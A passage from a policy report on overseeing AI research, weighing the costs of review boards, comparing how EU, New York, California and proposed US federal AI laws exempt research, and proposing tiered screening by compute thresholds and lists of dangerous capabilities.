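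SACHRP thinks abuses like the Tuskegee study have at least become less common, but it is unsure how much credit review boards deserve, because investigators are also better educated about ethics and medicine is more open. It sees no easy way to separate these causes without something like a randomized trial. Tuskegee is also an awkward example for defenders of review boards. Peter Buxtun, a social worker, complained about the study for years, and an official panel heard his objections and let it continue. The study ended after a reporter published the story.

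The history makes it likely that some outside check prevents serious abuse. It provides much less support for adding questions to an already long form, or for reviewing a survey as strictly as a drug trial.

### When is review worth its cost?

A simple formula shows what anyone defending a particular review would need to believe. Review of a class of projects pays when

**p × s × e × H > c**

p is the chance that a project is dangerous, s is the chance that review spots the danger, and e is the share of the harm that the board then prevents. H is the size of the harm in dollars, and c is the average cost of reviewing one project, which should include researchers' time, the delay, and the value of good projects that the board wrongly blocks. e will be less than 1 if the board's conditions only partly work, or if somebody else runs the same experiment.

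In a hypothetical case, review costs $5,000 per project and s × e is 0.5, so review averts half of the expected harm. If 1 project in 1,000 is dangerous, review is worth its cost when the harm from a dangerous project exceeds $10 million. If only 1 in 1,000,000 is dangerous, the harm must exceed $10 billion. If delay raises the cost to $50,000, both thresholds rise tenfold.

Few AI projects could do $10 billion of damage, but a pandemic could do far more. For a harm of $10 trillion, the same $5,000 review would be worth its cost even if only one project in a billion were dangerous, and nobody can estimate odds that small. This makes the formula easy to abuse, because a reviewer can justify examining any project by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

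Part of the answer is to apply the formula to each kind of project separately. Suppose that ten of 10,000 projects are dangerous, and that all ten are among the 200 that give models new abilities in biology or hacking. Reviewing everything would cost $50 million. Reviewing only the 200 would cost $1 million and catch the same ten. In practice, sorting would miss some dangerous projects, but even if it missed quite a few, it could still be a better use of reviewers' time than reviewing everything.

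Each added requirement should pass the same test. Suppose a new form costs $500 per project and raises the chance of spotting a danger by one percentage point. If 1 project in 1,000 is dangerous and e is 0.5, the harm must exceed $100 million for the form to be worth its cost. That threshold is ten times the one for the original review, even though the form costs a tenth as much. Mission creep often consists of such additions, each of which looks cheap by itself.

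The formula leaves out deterrence, which could make review more valuable than it appears. It also can't settle whether people have a right to informed consent regardless of what review costs. The formula is better suited to AI research with no human subjects, where the main reason for review is to prevent harm to outsiders.

### Measuring an AI board from its first day

IRBs spread before anyone had collected the data needed to judge them. A new AI board could collect such data from the start, and several of the measurements would be inputs to the formula.

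An outside team could estimate s by writing realistic test proposals, some with a hidden danger and some harmless, and slipping them in among the real ones. The harmless ones are needed because a board could catch every danger by objecting to everything. GAO lists mock protocols among the methods that experts have suggested for IRBs, though few people have studied them. GAO also ran undercover tests in 2009 and concluded, according to the title of the report that SACHRP cites, that the system was vulnerable to unethical manipulation.

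A small test would give only a rough estimate of a board's detection rate. If a board caught 15 of 20 planted dangers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 91%. The estimate would also be too high if real applicants hid their dangerous plans better than the test writers did. For catastrophic-risk work, the test applications might contain dangerous ideas, so very few people should write or see them.

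Duplicate review would measure consistency. The board would send a random sample of applications to two panels that could not confer. The raw agreement rate can mislead when most projects are harmless. If each panel flagged 5% of projects at random, the two would still agree on about 90% of them, so a 95% agreement rate would be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Two panels can also help estimate how many problems both missed. Suppose one finds 12 real problems and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second panel found half of the first panel's problems, which suggests that it finds about half of all problems. Its 10 are then about half of the total, so there are probably about 20. Together the panels found 16, leaving about four that both missed. This works only if the panels make independent mistakes. Reviewers with the same training may miss the same problems,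 which would make the estimate too low.

Introducing review in stages would come closest to the randomized trial that IRBs never had. If a board had to phase in its work anyway, it could draw lots to decide which labs or departments joined first, then compare them with those still waiting. The comparison could show effects on delay, safeguards and the projects people chose, but not on catastrophes. If each project had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, even 10,000 projects would produce an expected 0.01 catastrophes. Leaving the most dangerous work unreviewed to create a control group would also be reckless. Random assignment makes more sense for ordinary projects, where it is uncertain whether review does any good.

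The board should also log what review changed. Each record would include the plan before and after review, the reason for any change, and the time applicants and reviewers each spent, including preparation. Outside experts could then judge whether each change in a sample reduced a real risk or only improved the paperwork. If a question on the form had changed nothing in 500 applications, the board could be fairly confident that it changes fewer than 1 in 100, though the question might still deter people from proposing something worse.

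One federal board that reviewed studies for many sites kept such a record, at least of its workload, from its creation. *A Rare Opportunity* (2019) reports that the board approved 50 protocols in three years, after an average of 93 days and nearly three rounds of review each. Such records also need clear definitions. GAO found that an organization with eight boards had reported their combined number of protocols for each board, so the federal registry counted each protocol eight times.

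Logs can't include projects that never reached the board, so someone would have to survey researchers about what they had abandoned and why. The first survey should come before the board opens, to measure how often researchers drop projects for other reasons. The surveys should be anonymous and include researchers who never applied. Most of the researchers IFP interviewed would criticize their own boards only anonymously, for fear of losing funding or damaging their careers.

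The board should not run these tests on itself or treat any one score as its goal. SACHRP compares this risk to schools that teach to the test. A board could score well on speed by approving everything in a day, or on catching planted dangers by objecting to every application.

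## How do AI laws exempt research?

The simplest way to spare harmless research is to exempt it from a law altogether. AI laws already do this, using different criteria. The European Union exempts research according to its purpose, New York partly according to the institution that does it, and California according to the size of the model and its developer. These laws mostly require tests, documents and reports, and none requires researchers to get a committee's permission for each experiment. But an AI review board would also need criteria for what to exempt, and its designers could borrow any of these.

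### Purpose: the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and medical devices, and separate duties on general-purpose models like the ones behind chatbots. Research can involve any of these, so the Act has two main exemptions for it.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models that developers build and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. This second exemption doesn't cover tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions. A company can therefore test a hiring tool on invented applicants without complying with the Act. Before testing it on real applicants, the company must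 write a testing plan and meet other conditions, or work inside a test program that regulators supervise.

Both exemptions depend on two legal terms. A developer "places a model on the market" when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. A developer "puts a system into service" when it supplies the system for first use, which can include the developer's own use.

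### Does posting a model online end the exemption?

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that researchers could lose their exemption by publishing a model. The exemption in Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. A researcher who uploads a model to sharing platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face might therefore become the provider of a product. Article 2(8) would not help, because it stops applying once the model is on the market.

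This would be an odd result, since the leading machine learning conferences encourage authors to share their code and models. If an upload counted as a high-risk system, the researcher would have to manage its risks for as long as it existed, document the data and design choices, and make it accurate and secure. Fines for breaking such rules can reach €15 million. Releasing the system under an open-source license might not avoid these rules, because the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems.

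Wernick and Meding rely partly on a dictionary that defines research as systematic investigation aimed at contributing to knowledge. A scientist can investigate something without uploading anything, so publication might not be part of research. This argument is weak because other scientists need to check results, and in machine learning that often means running the model.

The best reply to Wernick and Meding is that releasing a research model may not be a "commercial" activity. The EU's guide to its product rules says that occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count as commercial. Wernick and Meding answer that officials judge each case separately, that nonprofit bodies can act commercially, and that the Act seems to treat most professional activity as commercial. But a student who posts one model alongside a thesis looks more like a hobbyist than a business. A university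 laboratory that regularly releases models with a corporate partner would have a weaker case.

Official statements don't settle the dispute over whether an upload counts as marketing. The European Commission has described the Act as not applying to research "before it is marketed or put into operation". Recital 97, part of the Act's nonbinding introduction, lists direct downloads among the ways a general-purpose model can reach the market. This supports Wernick and Meding's argument for such models, but leaves open whether an academic's upload is commercial.

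For now, they advise researchers to publish only a model, without the interface that would make it a working system, and to state that it is for scientific research, not high-risk uses. They concede that this advice fits general-purpose models poorly and would not protect someone whose model posed obvious risks. They would prefer the EU to confirm that researchers may publish, perhaps with a label warning that the model has not been through the Act's checks. The EU would also have to stop companies from using that route to avoid their duties.

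Wernick and Meding also think that neither exemption protects research on prohibited systems, even in a laboratory. This view is harder to accept because, under the wording of both exemptions, the whole regulation does not apply.

### When is a company's own use research?

Companies often use a model themselves before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) examines whether the Act covers this period. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organization that tests advanced models for dangerous behavior.

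Article 2(8) exempts at least some of the work of planning, training and testing a new model. But a company also puts a system into service when it uses the system itself, so on Pistillo's reading the exemption ends when the company's staff start to use it, even if nobody outside the company ever does.

The Act covers general-purpose models only once they are on the market. Recital 97 treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service, so a model used in an internal coding assistant might count. But the recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as the use doesn't affect people's rights. This exemption is probably a company's best defense, though it is less persuasive if the company uses the model to build its next product.

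A company could also claim that its internal system exists only for scientific research, which Article 2(6) exempts. On Pistillo's narrow reading of this exemption, a general assistant that sometimes helps scientists would not qualify, because research is not its sole purpose. The Act also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research but defines neither.

To fill the gap, Pistillo borrows from the EU's rules on chemicals, which make a similar distinction. Those rules define scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production, for example in a pilot plant. The comparison suggests considering both the scale and purpose of the work.

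Under this approach, training a small model in order to study its internal workings would be scientific. Making a "model organism" (a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden goal, so they can study it) would also be scientific. Improving the training methods for a company's next chatbot, or making its chips run more efficiently, would be product-oriented.

The distinction doesn't always work. Pistillo acknowledges that scale is a poor guide to whether something is science, citing the Large Hadron Collider. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in a product the following year. The EU's data protection law interprets scientific research much more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work.

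For catastrophic risks, the larger difficulty is that purely scientific research can still be dangerous. A team might train a model to design pathogens just to find out whether it could. The chemical rules handle this better than the wording of Article 2(6), because "controlled conditions" require researchers to take steps to limit people's exposure. An AI law could similarly exempt dangerous experiments only while they are securely contained.

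The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks throughout development, including before release. But this duty would not apply to a model that stays exempt from the Act.

### Institution: New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It regulates developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research.

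Anyone can look up whether a university is accredited, which is much easier than deciding whether each project is scientific. Some of the difficulty remains, though, because of the words "to the extent". A university that sold access to its model would presumably lose the exclusion for that activity. If the university trained the model with a company, officials would have to decide how much of the project was academic.

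The exclusion also treats similar work differently. Wernick and Meding point out that research units at companies such as Google and Meta do much the same kind of research as universities. New York's clause also wouldn't exempt an unaccredited independent research institute, even if it were more careful than a university.

The exclusion may matter little for now, because very few universities could afford such a model. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, not counting staff. If computing became cheaper, more universities could reach the threshold, and the exclusion would start to matter.

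### Size: California and Illinois

California's SB 53 has no exclusion for research or universities. It applies only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal rules, every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the authorities about critical safety incidents. Developers above the revenue threshold must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 expressly includes risks from these developers' internal use of frontier models, so a large company cannot avoid the law by not releasing a model.

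Illinois's SB 315, which the state legislature passed in 2026, follows much the same pattern. It also requires the larger developers to hire independent auditors.

The great advantage of a size threshold is that most researchers don't have to do anything to be exempt. A linguist who trains a small model doesn't have to prove that the work is scientific or ask anyone to confirm the exemption. Many IRBs eliminated this benefit by insisting on reviewing exempt projects. Developers can also estimate how many computing operations training will take before they start, which is easier than predicting how the model will be used.

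Revenue is a less sensible measure for universities. A large research university with a hospital may take in well over $500 million a year, almost none of it from AI. If it trained a frontier model and California counted tuition, grants and patients' bills as revenue, the university could face the same duties as a leading AI company. New York's exclusion avoids this problem, but it also removes the university's research from the law altogether.

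### What would federal law cover?

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. The bill does not exempt research or universities. It sorts developers into tiers by size, and each tier keeps the duties of those below it. The revenue and spending figures are totals for the previous three years.

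| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor each year; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed independent organization to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

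The spending test is more sensible for universities than California's revenue test. A rich university that spent $140 million on one model would remain in the lowest tier unless its other AI spending brought the total to $1 billion. It would have to publish a report if it released the model, but would not need an outside auditor.

The bill makes one allowance for research. Giving an outsider access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as "deploying" it, so the developer doesn't have to publish a report first. This lets a company send an unfinished model to safety testers.

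If a frontier model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its development, internal use or release, so even a model kept private would be covered. This power applies to every tier and would therefore cover a university's experiment as well as a company's.

The bill defines catastrophic risk by the harm a model could contribute to, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident involving weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of control. But this definition applies only to frontier models, so a smaller model that posed the same risk would be outside the bill. Officials could raise the computing threshold for frontier models but not lower it.

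It is also unclear how the bill treats fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The bill adds the operations used for fine-tuning to those used for the original training, so a student who slightly modified a company's frontier model might end up with a model above the threshold. The definition of a developer seems to require that the student personally used that much computing power, but clearer wording would help.

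The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft's frontier rules applied only to developers that met the same computing threshold and had more than $50 million in revenue. The revenue requirement would spare a small start-up but not a large university. The Future of Privacy Forum describes no research exemption in the draft.

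For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would instead stop states from imposing new duties on developers in certain areas, including disclosure, outside audits and incident reports related to catastrophic risk. If the Act displaced the corresponding parts of New York's law, the state's universities would lose most of the benefit of their exclusion, because the federal bill has no equivalent exclusion.

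Senators have discussed a stronger bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would cover only the most advanced models, such as those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-September the negotiators had not yet published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell how it would treat research.

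The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on December 4, 2026, would require independent safety tests before dangerous AI systems are "used or deployed" and would ban the most dangerous systems outright. If "used" includes a developer's own use, much internal research could not start until the tests were done. The ban makes the details of any research exemption especially important, because scientists may need to build a dangerous system to learn how to defend against it.

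### Four test cases

Four hypothetical projects illustrate the differences. In the first, a doctoral student posts a small essay-grading model online with a working demonstration. In the second, a hospital tries out an AI system that advises doctors on treating real patients. In the third, a university trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. In the fourth, a large AI company uses that much computation to train a model for research and uses the model only internally.

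| Project | Purpose: EU | Institution: New York | Size: California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's essay grader | Exempt until posted, then possibly high-risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hospital trial | Not exempt as laboratory testing, because it involves real patients | Not covered | Not covered |
| University's large model | Exempt while used only for science, but perhaps not after release | Exempt while the work is academic research | Covered, perhaps with the heavier duties |
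| Company's unreleased model | Training at least partly exempt; internal use disputed | Covered | Covered, including internal use |

The student's project shows how a purpose test can catch harmless work. The Act treats systems that grade students as high-risk because a bad grade can affect someone's education. That is a good reason to regulate products that schools use, but not to make a student maintain a risk management system for a thesis demonstration. The New York and California laws don't cover the project because its model is far too small.

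The hospital trial deserves some oversight because bad advice could injure a patient, so the EU is right not to treat it as an ordinary laboratory experiment. New York's and California's frontier laws don't cover the hospital, but this matters little because an IRB would normally review such a trial, and the FDA might regulate the software as a medical device. A review for catastrophic risk would add paperwork without making patients much safer.

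New York's exemption for universities makes no difference in either of these cases, because the projects fall below the state's computing threshold. If the state exempted universities without a size threshold, a harmless start-up would have duties that a university doing identical work would not.

New York's approach is the most likely to miss a danger from the university's large model. A model that could help someone plan a biological attack is just as dangerous when a university trains it, and a university may protect it from theft less well than a large company would. The EU's approach could also miss the danger while the university used the model only for science. California's would cover the model, though it would be better to apply duties suited to a university than to count its hospital's income.

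The company's unreleased model is the hardest case under the EU's AI Act. If the company uses it only to study how models reason, it has a fair claim to the scientific exemption. If it uses the model to improve its next product, Pistillo would say that the Act applies, but the company could reply that the use is purely internal. This dispute would not arise under the New York and California laws, because neither exempts a company's research. Those laws may cover a harmless project, but their duties fall mainly on the developer as a whole, so one more experiment should add little paperwork.

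All three approaches would probably fail to cover a dangerous variation on the student's project. Suppose the student instead adapts a specialized biology model to design more transmissible viruses, and posts it online. The project would need far fewer than 10^26 operations, so New York's and California's frontier laws would not apply. The EU's law might not apply either, because its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as education, employment and policing, but not the design of pathogens, and a specialized model may not be general-purpose. Biosecurity rules or criminal law might still apply.

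Of the three approaches, a size threshold best spares harmless research, and it also covers the large private models that a purpose test may exempt. Its main failure is that it misses small projects with unusually dangerous aims. A law could close much of that gap by keeping the threshold and also requiring review of any project that involves a capability on a short list of dangerous ones, whatever the project's size, purpose or institution.

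## Which projects should get full review, and which almost none?

A short list of dangerous capabilities would sort projects before review, as an IRB's three tiers are meant to. Tiers work well if most projects stay in the lightest one and the dangerous few reach people with time to study them. They fail if too many harmless projects reach the full board, or if the lighter tiers gradually take on the heavier tiers' requirements.

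### Why the first filter has to be narrow

Suppose researchers start 20,000 AI projects in a year, 20 of them dangerous, and a screen correctly classifies 95% of both the dangerous and the harmless projects. It would catch 19 of the 20 dangerous projects, but it would also wrongly flag 5% of the 19,980 harmless ones, or 999. Reviewers would see about 53 harmless projects for every dangerous one, and might well start approving projects out of habit.

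Now suppose the screen still catches 19 dangerous projects but clears 99.5% of harmless ones. It wrongly flags only about 100 harmless projects, so roughly one flagged project in six is dangerous. If the reviewers have 10,000 hours a year, they can spend 84 hours on each flagged project instead of 10.

A screen that looks for every kind of social harm would do far worse. Stanford's panel asked 16 of its first 41 teams to respond to its concerns. If a screen flagged harmless projects at that rate, reviewers would receive about 7,800 of them and have little more than an hour for each.

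In practice, a narrower screen will usually miss more dangers, but it can still be the better choice. Suppose it catches only 17 of the 20 dangerous projects, and the extra time raises the reviewers' chance of recognizing a danger from 50% to 90%. They would then identify about 15, compared with 9 or 10 under the broader screen.

The first filter also has to be quick because every project goes through it. A two-hour form would take researchers 40,000 hours a year, or about 20 full-time jobs, while a one-minute question would take about 330 hours.

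### What the Common Rule moved into lighter tiers

American officials faced a similar sorting problem when they revised the Common Rule, a process that ran from 2011 until the new rule took effect in January 2019. In 2015 they proposed to exclude some low-risk activities from the rule, with no check. Commenters asked who would decide that an exclusion applied and how anyone would document it. *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* (Walch-Patterson, 2020) reports that officials dropped the idea. They declared that oral history, journalism and a few other activities were not research under the rule, and turned several other proposed exclusions into exemptions.

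CITI Program's *Final Rule Material Changes to Exempt Determination Process* (2018) explains that the number of exempt categories rose from six to eight. Surveys and interviews can now be exempt even if researchers record names alongside sensitive answers, provided a board member checks the privacy safeguards. A new exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless tasks for adults who agree to them beforehand. For example, an experimenter might compare students who take a test in silence with students who take it while listening to music. The medical writer Evans reports that many laboratory studies of attitudes and learning that used to need review can now be exempt.

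Two more categories cover the storage and reuse of identifiable data or tissue when people have given broad consent to future research. Both require a limited board review, so *Understanding Broad Consent* calls this work exempt from the Common Rule "but not exempt from IRB oversight".

Before the revision, a reviewer considering a listed study for expedited review had to find that it posed no more than minimal risk. HHS, the federal health department, still posts that older wording. Now the reviewer presumes that a listed study meets this standard and must document the reasons for deciding otherwise. By default, studies approved through expedited review also no longer need continuing review.

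The list is outdated. HHS still posts the 1998 version, *Categories of Research Expedited Review Procedure 1998* (1998), and boards may not add to it. A minimal-risk study that doesn't fit one of its categories has to go to the full board. For example, the category for noninvasive procedures excludes x-rays. In 2017, SACHRP proposed a replacement that would have allowed expedited review of studies with a radiation dose of about one chest x-ray.

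### How light review gets heavier

The federal rules set a minimum, and institutions can do more. In a 1995 letter, the office that then oversaw the boards told institutions that they could review exempt research if they wished, and could use expedited review to do so. HHS says the letter's guidance on exempt research remains in effect.

Unclear categories give cautious administrators another reason to review exempt work. According to Walch-Patterson, a reviewer of a survey that records people's names could reasonably declare it exempt after checking its privacy safeguards, give it expedited review, or ask the researcher for more information. A reviewer who expects blame only for being too lenient has little reason to choose the quickest option. Officials had proposed a tool to help reviewers decide what was exempt, but researchers would not support it without a chance to test it.

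Institutions can also restore requirements that the government has removed. The University of Washington announced in *For the Record* (2026) that from June it would give new expedited studies an expiration date, normally after three years. Researchers with older studies would have to apply for continuing review, or the university would close their studies. A form every three years is a small burden, but the university's stated reasons for the change were new review software and the need to track active studies, not any new risk to participants.

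Extra questions about AI could have a similar effect. Makridis, Boese and colleagues tested a set of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs and found that the questions sped up review and made reviewers' work easier (*Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence*, 2023). The team also considers the questions relevant to exempt research. Researchers on exempt projects may do well to consider them, but requiring them to submit answers would in effect put their projects back under review.

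### Closed lists and open standards

A board can sort projects with a closed list of specific features, or with an open standard such as "more than minimal risk" that leaves the judgment to a reviewer.

The expedited list names safe activities, so more harmless studies fall outside it as research changes. A list of dangerous activities would instead omit new dangers as they arise. Since most AI projects are harmless, it makes more sense to list the dangerous activities and update the list often.

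An open standard could catch a danger that nobody had thought to list. But the Common Rule's comparison with the risks of daily life hardly helps with a model that finds flaws in software. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. Reviewers would often be guessing, and would probably disagree even more than the 14 boards did over one hospital project.

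The closed list considered here has three criteria: training compute, named capabilities, and access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Each leads to different mistakes about which projects need full review.

| Filter | Harmless work it would flag | Dangerous work it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a threshold | Large models with ordinary uses | Small specialized models, and cheap modifications of existing ones |
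| Named dangerous capabilities | Some defensive research | Dangers that nobody has listed or that the researchers don't expect |
| Access to frontier weights | Many studies of how models work internally | Work on less advanced models that anyone can download |
| "More than minimal risk" | Anything that makes a reviewer nervous | Dangers that the reviewer doesn't recognize |

A compute threshold exempts smaller training runs, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways around it. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for the original training. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can produce similar abilities with much less computation. A developer can also improve a model's answers without further training by letting it compute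 for longer when it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds are useful as a first screen but can't govern what happens after training.

Experts also disagree about where to put the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements. The proposed thresholds for starting licensing or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25 operations, a thousandfold difference, and those for banning training range from 10^24 to 10^27.

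Restricting access to frontier weights delays the spread of similar capabilities for only a limited time. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

### How fast does a compute threshold age?

As training methods and data improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates that this amount falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

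Suppose that a dangerous ability now takes 10^26 operations to train, at the cost of $140 million calculated earlier for a run of that size. If chip rental prices stayed the same, three years of progress would have these effects:

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after three years | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10^25 | $17.5 million |
| 10 times | 10^23 | $140,000 |
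| 50 times | 8 × 10^20 | About $1,100 |

Even in the slowest case, a developer could reach the same ability with an eighth of the computation and stay well below a fixed threshold.

Ho warns that the evidence is poor, because the estimates rely on small sets of models and developers often don't disclose how much computation they used. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment that Ho discusses, the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern is common, people with small budgets may benefit less than the table suggests. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests faster progress, but it uses subjective weights to reach its headline figure, and the median of its trends is 16 times a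 year.

Running a model is also getting cheaper, which makes it easier to give a model new abilities without extra training. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

If regulators kept lowering the threshold, each cut would bring in more harmless projects. At 10^23 operations, the threshold in this example would catch training runs that many university departments could afford. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

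Setting a threshold is difficult partly because people want it to do two things. It has to fall as training becomes more efficient if it is to keep catching a known danger, but it should rise as the largest models grow if it is to pick out the models most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before. A list of named capabilities can cover the known dangers in models of any size, so that the threshold can rise with the largest models. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, which would make more sense if the bill also had such a list.

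### Three tiers for AI research

An AI board could combine these filters as follows:

| Tier | Which projects | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Anything not on the closed list | A linguist tests how well chatbots translate Welsh legal terms | None |
| Specialist check | Projects that involve a listed capability, frontier weights or training above the threshold | A university team studies how a frontier model works, using weights lent by the company | One expert checks the plan and how the team will secure the weights |
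| Full review | Listed projects that could create or greatly increase a dangerous capability | A team trains a biology model to predict which mutations would make a virus spread more easily | A panel that includes biosecurity experts must approve the plan before training starts |

Every listed project would go to a specialist first. In the earlier example, the narrow screen flagged 19 dangerous projects and about 100 harmless ones. If specialists sent 18 of the dangerous projects and 20 of the harmless ones to the panel, it would see 38 projects a year, nearly half of them dangerous. The two steps together would miss 2 of the 20 dangerous projects, so specialists should refer a project to the panel when in doubt.

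In *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a different way to sort medical AI projects, based on their stage of development and potential effect on people. This suits a hospital because an early algorithm that no doctor uses can't give a patient bad advice. The same method would be a poor guide to catastrophic-risk work, because the virus model would be dangerous as soon as it worked. Someone could steal it before its developers used it.

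Projects also need a way to move to a higher review tier. If a model unexpectedly showed a listed capability, its developers would have to pause that part of the work, keep the model and the results private, and tell a specialist within, say, two working days. The specialist would then choose the tier. The rest of the project could continue.

The trigger for reporting has to be specific because research often produces unexpected results. The linguist wouldn't need to report that a chatbot was unexpectedly good at Welsh, but a team would need to report finding that the coding assistant it had built could break into well-defended servers. The board could publish a test and a threshold score for each listed capability so that researchers knew what to report.

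Categories of work should also be able to move to a lighter tier of review, because otherwise the tiers will only get stricter. If specialists have checked hundreds of similar projects and found nothing that needed changing, the board should consider exempting that kind of work.

### What if the danger comes as a surprise?

A critic could object that dangerous abilities can emerge from ordinary work. A company might train a model to write better software and find that it had also become good at hacking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes the related point that tests for dangerous capabilities fail to address unknown failure modes. On this view, letting thousands of projects start without review is reckless.

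This is a good reason to expect the closed list to miss something, but a weak argument for reviewing every project in advance. Reviewers can only examine a plan. If the people who know the project best don't expect a dangerous result, a panel reading their description usually won't either. At the earlier figure of $5,000 per review, examining the projects that the narrow screen cleared would cost about $99 million. Under a reporting rule, reviewers would instead focus on projects that had already shown some evidence of danger.

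Outsiders sometimes notice a danger the researchers have underestimated, as Stanford's panel did with the tool for predicting toxicity. The board could add that kind of work to its list so that the next project like it gets a specialist check.

Reporting works only if researchers test for the ability, recognize it and are willing to tell someone. They will be less willing if a report leads the board to halt all their work, so penalties should be for hiding a dangerous result rather than for getting one. A report also comes too late if the team has already posted the model online.

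These weaknesses matter most for the largest training runs, where unfamiliar abilities are most likely to appear. The compute threshold is useful here because nobody has to name the danger in advance. Before such a run, a specialist could require secure storage for the weights and tests at several points during training. A small, ordinary model probably can't do anything dangerous that older public models couldn't, so a duty to report surprises should be enough for most projects.

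## Who should decide that a project is exempt?

A closed list exempts most AI projects from review, but someone still has to decide that a particular project isn't on it. Researchers could certify this themselves in a binding declaration that nobody checks beforehand, or an official at their institution could decide. Researchers know the project better, but officials know the rules better and have less to gain from a lenient answer.

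### How a determination becomes a review

An official has to know what researchers plan to do before confirming that their study is exempt, so the researchers have to file an application and wait. Georgetown University's *Exempt Research* describes exempt work as "not exempt from IRB submission", and only the board's personnel may declare it exempt. According to Ohio State's *Exempt Research*, a determination there typically takes about three weeks, and the office can ask for clarification or reject the request. At that pace, the 20,000 AI projects in the earlier example would wait a combined 1,150 years, although the researchers could do other work in the meantime.

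Officials reviewing an application can easily go beyond deciding whether it fits an exempt category. Under the University of Rochester's *Exempt Status Determination* (2024), the board may refuse an exemption whenever it has a concern about subjects' welfare. The board had also declined to use two of the eight federal categories because the government had given too little guidance on them. In *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research*, Loe, Winkelman and Robertson (2016) examined the policies of the top 50 research institutions and found "over-compliance", with exempt research frequently going through the same process as non-exempt research.

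### The tool that regulators dropped

In 2015, the officials revising the Common Rule proposed that federal agencies build an online tool that would use answers to questions about a study to determine whether it was exempt (Federal Register, 2017). If the answers were accurate, the institution could rely on the result as a "safe harbor". Institutions could choose not to use the tool, but then someone who knew the exemption categories would have to decide. Researchers could not exempt their own studies without the tool, because of their conflict of interest.

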